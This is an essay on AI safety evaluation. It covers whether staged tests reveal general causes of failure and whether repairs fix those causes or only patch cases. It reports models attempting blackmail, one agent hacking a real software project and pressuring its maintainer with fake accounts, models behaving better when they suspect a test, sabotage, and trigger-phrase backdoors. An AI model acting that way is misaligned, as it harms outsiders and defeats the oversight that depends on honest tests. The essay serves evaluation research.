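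Their argument, like an operational profile, weights each input by how often it occurs. It is a strong objection to reading a 96 per cent blackmail rate as a forecast. It doesn't rebut premise 3, because an unusual input can expose a cause that ordinary inputs also trigger, as Nicely's prime numbers did with the Pentium. Attackers routinely choose inputs for today's models, and the essay gives little reason to think they will stop when models become more powerful.

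Barnett and colleagues add that blackmail is human behaviour, so it cannot be evidence that AI has alien drives. That may be right, but a superintelligence with ordinary selfish human preferences could also be dangerous, as one commenter on their essay notes.

Defenders of contrived tests often say the aim is to learn which conditions produce which behaviour, whether or not those conditions are typical. They also stress that models from every major developer resorted to blackmail. A quirk of one company's training is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the models were all given much the same script, so the result doesn't show that they would behave alike in a different situation. It would help if evaluators reported how many scenarios they tried before one produced a failure, because a failure on the third attempt is more worrying than one that took hundreds.

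Another defense is that real use can also be strange. Some programmers leave coding agents running unattended overnight in a loop that repeats the same instructions until the work is done. Companies write instructions full of capital letters and dire warnings. Some models reject today's date and dismiss real news as fabricated. During ordinary internal work at Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 once switched on a setting whose name included a warning that anyone who misused it would be fired. Lynch and colleagues mention a case, not staged by any evaluator, in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a volunteer because he had rejected its contribution to a software project.

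These examples show that pressure, lack of supervision and confusion about what is real are all part of ordinary use, but not that the particular combination in the blackmail study ever occurs. Evaluators could make failures harder to dismiss by copying the odd conditions that programmers already create.

### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing how well models could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took actions that went beyond the test and affected real people or organizations. In the worst of these runs, it submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's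 *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that it caused no real-world harm.

UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off their safeguards against hacking. It had not told them to stay off the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. In August the institute urged caution in interpreting the incident and saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

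Willison's reaction is reasonable if the question is how often ordinary users will see such an attack. But the incident counts against the view that failures in tests come from inputs chosen to produce them. The institute wanted to measure skill at hacking a permitted target, and nobody had designed the exercise to lead the model to attack an outsider. The model seems to have turned to that attack on its own after its other approaches failed.

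During the attack, Mythos 5 called the real people "personas", as if the evaluators had invented them. The attack may have been an honest mistake about what was real, in which case better information would have prevented it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by replaying the incident with altered information.

A long task produces more text than a model can process at once, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The investigators used this feature in four steps:

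1. They took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code.
2. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, or that the internet was real.
3. In some runs they let the model continue, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions so that nobody could be hurt.
4. In others they stopped and asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

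With about four insertions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits. With all 16 insertions, it still continued the attack in every run the investigators observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

These results make an honest mistake an unlikely explanation. The model could state the relevant facts when somebody asked, and a direct prohibition stopped it 88 per cent of the time, so it was able to give up the attack. What it failed to do, in the middle of the task, was draw the conclusion from the facts for itself. Other models had a milder version of the same problem. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said the attack would do real harm. (With a simpler question, whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in only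 three.)

This is also the best evidence so far for Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's argument. An evaluator who had only asked Mythos 5 about the attack would have drawn the wrong conclusion from its correct answer.

**Bad reasons.** Mythos 5 often justified the attack with poor arguments. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, and the model took this to mean that the maintainer was an AI. A human who used such assistants would have had the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 such invalid arguments and found that all of them favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suggest that the model engaged in *motivated reasoning*, in which the goal of finishing a task affects what one accepts as true.

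The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly everything in a hacking exercise is simulated and a model might lean towards that answer without any motive. Two other findings are harder to explain that way. Mythos 5 became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as it continued with the task, although the evidence did not support this, and it made more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models did. The investigators attribute the behaviour to training that rewards finishing tasks, but they had no access to training details and describe their evidence as indirect.

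**Other triggers.** The investigators built 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out whether the incident was a one-off, and counted how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
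| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Anthropic's own replays from one point in the original transcript showed a similar contrast. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have a zero in the table, but they gave different reasons for holding back. Opus 5.5 mainly said that an attack would be harmful or outside the limits. GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles, so it might well attack if the obstacles were smaller. This difference is what someone interested in the cause most needs to know, and a count of failures does not show it.

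The 100 exercises show that the cause was not specific to one project or maintainer. But they were all hacking exercises, and the investigators make no claim about other kinds of work. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the underlying failures are "not necessarily specific to cyber incidents". That leaves open whether they also occur outside hacking, which someone would have to test with long, difficult tasks unrelated to security.

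### When a model suspects a test

In staged tests, an AI model sometimes writes in its reasoning that its situation looks invented, and this can distort the results in either direction. Rocket engineers never face this problem, because a rocket's program can't consider whether a scenario is real.

If a model concludes that its surroundings are simulated, it may do things it would not do to real people, in which case the test overestimates the danger. But if it concludes that evaluators are checking its conduct, it may behave better than usual, in which case the test underestimates the danger.

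In the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. The difference suggests that suspecting a test improves the model's behaviour, but it could also arise because the researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote, and a model already heading towards blackmail might be more likely to write that the situation is real.

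Lynch and colleagues report a later experiment that changed the suspected cause directly. When researchers suppressed the internal activity that represents being tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent. This is better evidence, although suppressing that activity may have other effects too. Models also don't always behave well when they suspect a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test and in 4 of the 8 in which it did not.

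A new model can also look safer than an old one just because it suspects a test more often. Suppose both models misbehave in 20 per cent of the runs they take to be real and 2 per cent of the runs they suspect are tests. If the old model suspects a test in 10 per cent of runs, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 2, or 18.2 per cent. If the new model suspects a test in 90 per cent of runs, its measured rate is 3.8 per cent.

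Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of its conduct, in only 2 per cent of the hacking exercises. Newer Claude models raised it much more often and attacked much less, so the investigators could not say how much of the improvement was real. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra's 32 per cent attack rate may be higher than it would be on the real internet, because the model correctly stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated.

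The July incident is a good reason to count a failure even when the model had said that nothing was real, because Mythos 5 said the same about real people. In the four earlier incidents that Anthropic found, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes that a situation is real will do harm whenever it mistakes a real situation for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has called its surroundings simulated. This seems right for premise 3, although it does not make the measured rate any more accurate.

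A good result is no easier to interpret than a bad one. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed cases. In an account of the same work, UK AISI warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that the tests might not catch this.

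### Rates too low to observe

Even a perfectly realistic test can miss a rare failure. If a model does something terrible in one conversation in 10 million, evaluators who run 10,000 conversations will almost certainly miss it, but a billion conversations with the public will produce about 100 cases. By the 3/n rule, evaluators would need 30 million conversations without a failure to rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence.

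In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a way to forecast rare harmful answers from a small sample of prompts. They estimate the probability that each prompt will produce a harmful answer, even if it is tiny, whereas evaluators usually record only whether it did. They then study how the highest probability in the sample rises as the sample grows. Suppose the highest probability is one in a million among 100 prompts, one in 100,000 among 1,000 prompts, and one in 10,000 among 10,000 prompts. If the trend continues, it will be one in 100 among a million prompts. They reported useful forecasts for up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested.

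The forecast assumes that the public's prompts will resemble the tested ones and that the trend has no sudden jumps. It would have missed the Zune's failure, because the chance of freezing jumped from zero to certain in a single day.

Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* sets out a more ambitious plan, to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without finding an input that causes one. The researchers start with a description of the inputs a model might receive, including very unlikely ones. They then calculate roughly how the numbers inside the model would be distributed after each stage of processing, up to the output. A detector judges whether the output would be catastrophic, and the calculation gives the probability that it would be.

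Such an estimate could help identify models that behave well only because they suspect a test. A model pretending to be harmless would presumably mistake a test for reality occasionally, perhaps too rarely for anyone to observe. If the estimate could detect that tiny probability, it would distinguish the model from one that is really harmless.

The plan is far from working, because nobody knows how to build a reliable detector of catastrophes and the center's methods had not yet outperformed *importance sampling*. In this established technique, testers try dangerous inputs more often than users would and count each failure for less to compensate. If they try one kind of input 1,000 times as often, each failure counts as a thousandth of a failure.

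The center's illustration shows how much an estimate of risk depends on understanding the cause. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active for one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is negligible. But if a single cause activates all 20 together, as one programming mistake shut down both of Ariane's computers, the probability is one in 100.

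## Repairing the case or the cause in trained networks

In Yudkowsky's story, people had written the rocket's program, so the engineers could find the faulty line and change it.

A neural network has no such line. It consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts in tiny steps until the network does well on a very large number of examples. When Claude attempted blackmail in Anthropic's staged test, there was no written rule that developers could delete to prevent it. Developers can train the network on more examples, usually of better behaviour, and then test what has changed.

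The extra training may change the network's behavior only in situations that resemble the new examples. It would then be a *patch*, which removes a known failure without necessarily removing its cause. Or the training may alter whatever produced the failure, so that the network also behaves better in situations the developers never thought of. Premise 3, that the cause is not specific to S, is useful in practice for networks only if developers can sometimes alter that cause.

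### The objection that networks are not programs

In 2023 some machine-learning researchers objected that lessons from rocketry and computer security do not carry over to their field. An ordinary program often crashes if one bit changes, but a network usually works almost as well after someone removes a few of its weights at random. Replacing one component of a network with a different design also often makes little difference. On this view, a strange failure on one input is not evidence that the whole system is unsound.

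They also argued that training lacks the adversary that makes security hard. A defense that stops 99 per cent of new attacks on a computer will soon stop almost none, because attackers switch to the methods that still work. But if a training method gives an AI good values 99 per cent of the time, nothing in the mathematics of training seeks out the 1 per cent of cases where it fails.

Their third argument is that enough pain, hunger or exhaustion could probably make anyone act badly, yet we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. They said we should judge people and AIs by whether they try to stay out of such situations.

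Critics replied that a network can tolerate random damage without having learned the right thing. Networks that still work after losing many weights can misread handwritten digits when an attacker slightly alters the image.

Adversaries are also not entirely absent. Users attack AI models after release, and training could produce an AI that works against its developers. The objectors accept both points, but say developers should aim never to create such an AI, as Arbital's non-adversarial principle also recommends. So the two sides disagree mainly about how likely ordinary training is to create one.

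The objection does change what an investigator should look for. The Zune's fault was in a single loop, but a general cause in a network could be a mistaken rule of thumb that is spread over many weights and affects the network's response to a large class of inputs.

Some recent work suggests that networks have more identifiable parts than many researchers believed. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated that about 90 per cent of the "neuron poles" in one large language model have one main function. A neuron is one of the network's small computing units, and its two poles are its positive and negative activity, which Cammarata counts separately. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls this an important result but warns that it does not mean researchers will soon understand networks fully. Even if researchers knew what most of the parts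 do, they would still need to find out which combination of them leads to blackmail.

### The ring on the Go board

The clearest evidence that a network can have a general flaw comes from Go. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Computer programs have been far better than any human at Go for years.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program only to beat KataGo, a leading Go program. The new program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could beat it. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, and then surrounded the ring. KataGo misjudged the danger to the ring and lost it. Human experts could use the same method without a computer, and it also worked against other superhuman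 programs.

KataGo's developer responded by adding hand-written positions containing such rings to its training. From December 2022, 0.08 per cent of the games KataGo played against itself in training started from these positions, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense and two of their own by training new attackers against each one. The number of search steps in the table measures how far the program looks ahead before each move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues put the superhuman level at 64 steps.

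| Defense | Against the original attacker | Against new ring attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions | Never lost | Lost 56% of games at 65,536 search steps |
| Nine rounds of training, each against a new attacker | Usually won | Lost 42% at 65,536 steps, and 81% to a different attacker at 512 steps |
| A different type of network | Lost 2.5% at 512 steps | Lost 78% at 65,536 steps |

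The new attacks varied the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it. People find these differences slight and can defend against all the versions about equally well, but the programs could not. Practice improved KataGo's play against the rings it trained on, but it still misjudged other rings in much the same way. Its training data was like Beta's list of exceptions in Lakatos's classroom, which was correct about every solid it included but could miss others.

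The third defense tested a suggestion by KataGo's developer that the type of network was at fault. KataGo's network processes the board in small neighbourhoods, so it might have learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that rule might fail for large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly, to play Go at professional strength. It also lost to ring attacks, so the type of network is not the main cause, though they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They now suspect the training, in which a program plays only against copies of itself and may never meet an opponent who exploits rings.

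One attack had nothing to do with rings. It led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped it from capturing one back. The attack won 91 per cent of games against a December 2023 version of KataGo using 512 search steps, but won less often when KataGo searched further. Like the small cube on top of the larger one, this was a separate fault, which even perfect handling of rings would not have prevented.

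These failures satisfy premise 3 better than most of the engineering cases. Investigators can describe the cause, a poor judgment of whether rings are safe, without mentioning any particular game, and that description helped them find failures nobody had yet seen. But it describes only behaviour, and nobody has found the part of the network responsible.

The defenses helped somewhat. The attacker that won 81 per cent of its games at 512 search steps won only 4 per cent at 4,096. KataGo also remained as strong in normal play, so people who only wanted a practice partner could ignore the flaw. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large and varied enough collection of attacks might work. The obstacle is the computing needed to find those attacks, which in their nine rounds was 18 times as much as defending against them took.

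### A narrow fault that spread

If mistakes in a network can share a cause, deliberately training one in should sometimes affect the network's behavior elsewhere. Jan Betley and colleagues reported an example in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with code that contained security holes and didn't mention the holes. None of the examples discussed ethics or AI.

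The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of them, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time; some said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to those questions.

Two further experiments help explain why. In the first, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a computer security class. The wider misbehaviour did not appear. Since the code was as bad as before, the harm must have come from what the examples implied about the assistant that wrote it, which could have been either a helpful teacher or a saboteur.

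In the second experiment, the model learned to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. It then gave hostile answers to other questions, but again only when the phrase appeared. An evaluator who did not know the phrase could have run many tests and found nothing wrong. The fault had a rare trigger and broad effects, as premise 3 allows.

Later work looked for the shared cause inside the models. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a pattern of internal activity associated with villainous characters became stronger in models with this problem, and that adjusting the pattern could increase or reduce the misbehaviour. They also found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to restore a model. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues took a similar pattern from one misbehaving model and used it to suppress misbehaviour in others trained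 on different harmful data. That result would be hard to explain if every bad answer had a separate cause.

Still, the researchers had deliberately installed this fault and chosen questions that brought it out, and even on those questions about four in five answers were acceptable. The experiments show that some failures in networks have a broad cause, but not what share of the failures found in staged tests do.

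### Training on the test, or on the reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes what worked when Anthropic tried to stop its models from blackmailing people. This effort gave Anthropic a chance to find out whether good behaviour spreads as easily as bad.

The researchers first looked for the cause. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools and could not act. They concluded that this training had not taught the models how to behave when running a company's email, so the models relied on what they had learned from internet text, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AIs. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which fits the suspicion that models in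 such tests are partly continuing a familiar plot.

The obvious repair was to train on situations like the test. The researchers generated thousands of dilemmas in which an AI had a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it, and kept only the responses in which it behaved well. They compared this data with other training data by the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests: blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime. The amounts of data are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

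| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also reasons about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

Surprisingly, training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting almost the same temptation reduced misbehaviour by only a third. Adding the reasons for resisting reduced it much more, even though the AI's actions in the examples were the same.

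In the last row, a user asks for advice about, for example, reaching a reasonable goal by getting around somebody's oversight. The assistant, which faces no temptation itself, gives a careful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Training on these conversations matched the best result from the similar dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth of the data.

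The dilemmas in the training data were built to resemble the tests, so a score of 1 per cent does not show whether the training had reached the cause. The researchers also used a separate automated audit that covers a much wider range of misbehaviour. Training on the similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in that audit. The model trained on giving advice had the best overall score of the models they compared.

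Anthropic's released models followed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the artificial dilemmas and almost stopped attempting blackmail, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues regard this kind of repair as risky because it makes a known failure harder to detect without much reducing misbehaviour in general. After such a repair, a company can no longer rely on the blackmail test to warn it of wider misbehaviour.

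The content of the examples mattered at least as much as their subject. Claude rewrote each answer in the advice to fit the constitution more closely. When the researchers left out that step, misbehaviour was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no extra training. In separate experiments, they reduced a model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent by training it on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, none of which were written to target the blackmail test.

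These figures have limitations. The researchers tried many versions of their data, and some may have done well on the three tests partly by luck, because a test used repeatedly to choose a method is no longer completely independent. They also worked mainly with Anthropic's smaller models and say they do not fully understand why several of their methods work. The audit is broader than the three tests but still covers a limited set of failures.

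Another experiment helps explain why good examples alone can be so weak. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they were supposed to behave, then fine-tuned them on examples. Two models fine-tuned on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on first. So the examples alone do not determine what a network learns. Ten thousand refusals to blackmail someone are equally consistent with a rule against hurting people and a rule against using secrets found in an email account. A network with only the second rule might still sabotage an experiment.

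Betley's security class is the same point in reverse, since an innocent request changed what the model learned from identical code.

Anthropic has not found a reliable way to make repairs generalize. Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The advice data are therefore evidence that a repair can reach beyond its examples, but they give little reason to think that most repairs do.

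### Right once or right every time

Behaviour in a moral dilemma is hard to score because people can disagree about what a model should have done. Elementary questions avoid that difficulty, but they raise the similar problem of whether a model that answers one correctly has learned to answer questions of that kind or only that one.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model must list the color of the third letter of each word in a picture of a neon sign. The researchers, at Google, first collected absurd mistakes that users had posted on social media. They then wrote new questions, so that a developer who had corrected the famous mistakes one at a time would gain no direct advantage. They grouped closely related questions into families of four.

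The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. With several chances, each of them could find a right answer in every family of question variants. But their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. The worst of the 18 models had a gap of 80 percentage points between its score with several chances and its score for consistency.

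Part of this fall is arithmetic. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will give four right answers in a row 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴) and 16 in a row only 61 per cent of the time. A low consistency score matters a great deal to anyone who wants to run the model unattended, but it does not establish a general flaw, because scattered mistakes with no common cause could produce it.

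The distribution of the mistakes is better evidence. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with perception than with text. This suggests a weakness in how the models process images rather than carelessness. The directed search kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the error rates do not show how often a model will fail on easy questions in general.

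Separating chance from a dependence on wording requires comparing the effects of repeating a question and rephrasing it. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports such a comparison for four older or smaller models. Each answered up to 150 questions from each of three standard tests, in seven equivalent wordings, five times per wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, rephrasing a question changed whether the answer was correct more often than repeating it did. On one test, Qwen-3 8B disagreed with itself in 6.6 per cent of repeated answers and in 17.2 per cent of answers to different wordings.

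So some wrong answers are triggered by particular wordings, and a developer who tests a repair only by repeating the original question will miss them. Rephrasing the question is an easy first check but a weak one, because a patch that covers every wording of the neon-sign question may still leave the model unable to count coffee mugs.

### The case for patching

Developers may not need to find the cause. Barnett and colleagues, who doubt that odd inputs tell us much about superintelligent AI, point out that models became far easier to control and far better at following instructions between GPT-1 and GPT-5, even though nobody discovered a key solution to alignment in that time. OpenAI released its models, watched for problems, and patched them in the next version, much as manufacturers made cars and aircraft safer.

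This argument is serious, because anyone who has used the models can see that they have improved, mostly in ordinary use rather than on a handful of tests. But the improvement doesn't show whether patches or deeper changes caused it, since over the same years developers also built much larger models and changed how they trained them. *Teaching Claude Why* is an example of watching for problems and fixing them in the next version, and it found that one way of doing this worked much better than another.

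Patching individual cases can also produce a general fix. A network can fit a few similar examples with a narrow rule, but as the examples become more varied, a general rule may be the easiest way to fit them all. Kutasov and colleagues found some evidence for this when they added tools the model did not need to ordinary safety conversations and varied the instructions it received. Scores on the blackmail tests then improved faster during training, although the users' requests had not changed.

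In Go, nine rounds of attack and defense were not varied enough, since every attacker in those rounds exploited a ring of stones. It is an open question whether 900 rounds would be. Chatbot developers at least have an advantage over the Go researchers, because millions of users supply them with varied failures.

According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, when the company finds a new kind of failure, it often builds a fixed test for it and runs that test on later models. This should catch the failure if it comes back. OpenAI says a central research question is how well such measurements apply to unfamiliar situations.

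In one recent study, models that did better on a test also tended to do better in real use. Models that often reasoned about what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. One would expect the opposite if they were behaving well only for the evaluators. These results support using the tests to compare models, at least for this kind of behaviour, but they don't show whether a repair fixed the cause of a particular failure or only the case that revealed it.

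Patching works only if people can notice and survive the failures. Barnett and colleagues expect this to be true of AI, because they think it will pass through a long middle period in which it is neither helpless nor able to take over the world, and developers could keep finding and correcting problems during that time. They compare AI in this period to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not conquer anyone. They therefore reject the claim that developers will have only one try with a superintelligence.

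If the middle period is long and the failures in it are visible, this is a good reason to expect patching to keep working. A commenter on their essay replies that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until models are very capable, so there would be nothing to patch beforehand. Betley's hidden phrase shows how a broad fault could go unnoticed even in a model people use every day. The record since GPT-1 includes only the failures people noticed, so it cannot show how many they missed.

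Patching is therefore as reasonable for a rude answer or a miscount of coffee mugs as it was for the word processor. But for an agent that could do something irreversible, developers need a way to tell before release whether a repair has fixed the cause.

### Failures held back from the repair

The best available check is to withhold some failures from the people and programs that make the repair, then test the repaired model on those failures. They should become rarer if the training changed a cause they share with the known failures, but remain if it changed only the model's behavior on the known cases.

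Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 per cent of the situations that the developers will train on, and in 20 per cent of a second set that they hold back. The repair lowers the first rate to 1 per cent, a drop of 19 points. If the second rate falls only to 18 per cent, 2 of those 19 points have carried over, or about 11 per cent. If it falls to 4 per cent, 16 points have carried over, or about 84 per cent, and a shared cause becomes the much better explanation.

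The result depends on which failures developers hold back from training. If Anthropic had set aside a random tenth of its artificial dilemmas, the repaired model would probably have done well on them because they closely resembled the rest. The audits were informative because they differed from the training data in subject and form. Developers should therefore hold back whole kinds of failure rather than a random sample of cases.

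But a failure can also be too different to be a fair test. If developers corrected how KataGo judges rings, it might still lose to the player who accepts the two stones it gives away, and that loss would not show that the repair had failed. The developers need to say in advance which other failures their diagnosis predicts, as Tim Coe did with his model of the Pentium's divider. Otherwise they can attribute every remaining failure to another cause.

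Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, applied this sort of check to ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. AI agents proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on a single chip, and kept improving their scores on public tests. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

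This is good evidence that the repairs did more than raise particular scores. It is weaker evidence about general flaws, because the agents worked on one failure at a time and each repair had to carry over mainly to other instances of that failure. Stronger evidence would be a repair for deception that also reduced, say, sabotage, if the developers had predicted that the two shared a cause.

Good results on held-back failures can be misleading if the model has learned to recognize tests. In a LessWrong discussion, *broadening the training set for alignment*, one commenter calls measurement with a held-back set "the whole hard part" of such proposals. The same discussion raises the possibility that training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like the tests made it more likely to suspect it was being tested. The held-back set should therefore include records of real work, or exercises in which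 the model rarely suspects a test.

The Go experiments suggest a stricter test, which is to search for new attacks on the repaired model, as Tseng and colleagues did with KataGo. It is useful to know how much more effort the new attack takes than the old one and whether it exploits the same mistake.

Researchers can also look inside the network. Lindsey's team at Anthropic now spends much of its time tracing unwanted behaviour to its root causes, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so transcripts are less informative. One candidate cause of emergent misalignment is the internal pattern associated with villainous characters. If a model gives better answers after retraining and the pattern no longer appears, the training has probably repaired the cause. If the answers are better but the pattern still appears in the same situations, the old behaviour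 will probably return when someone asks a question the training examples did not cover.
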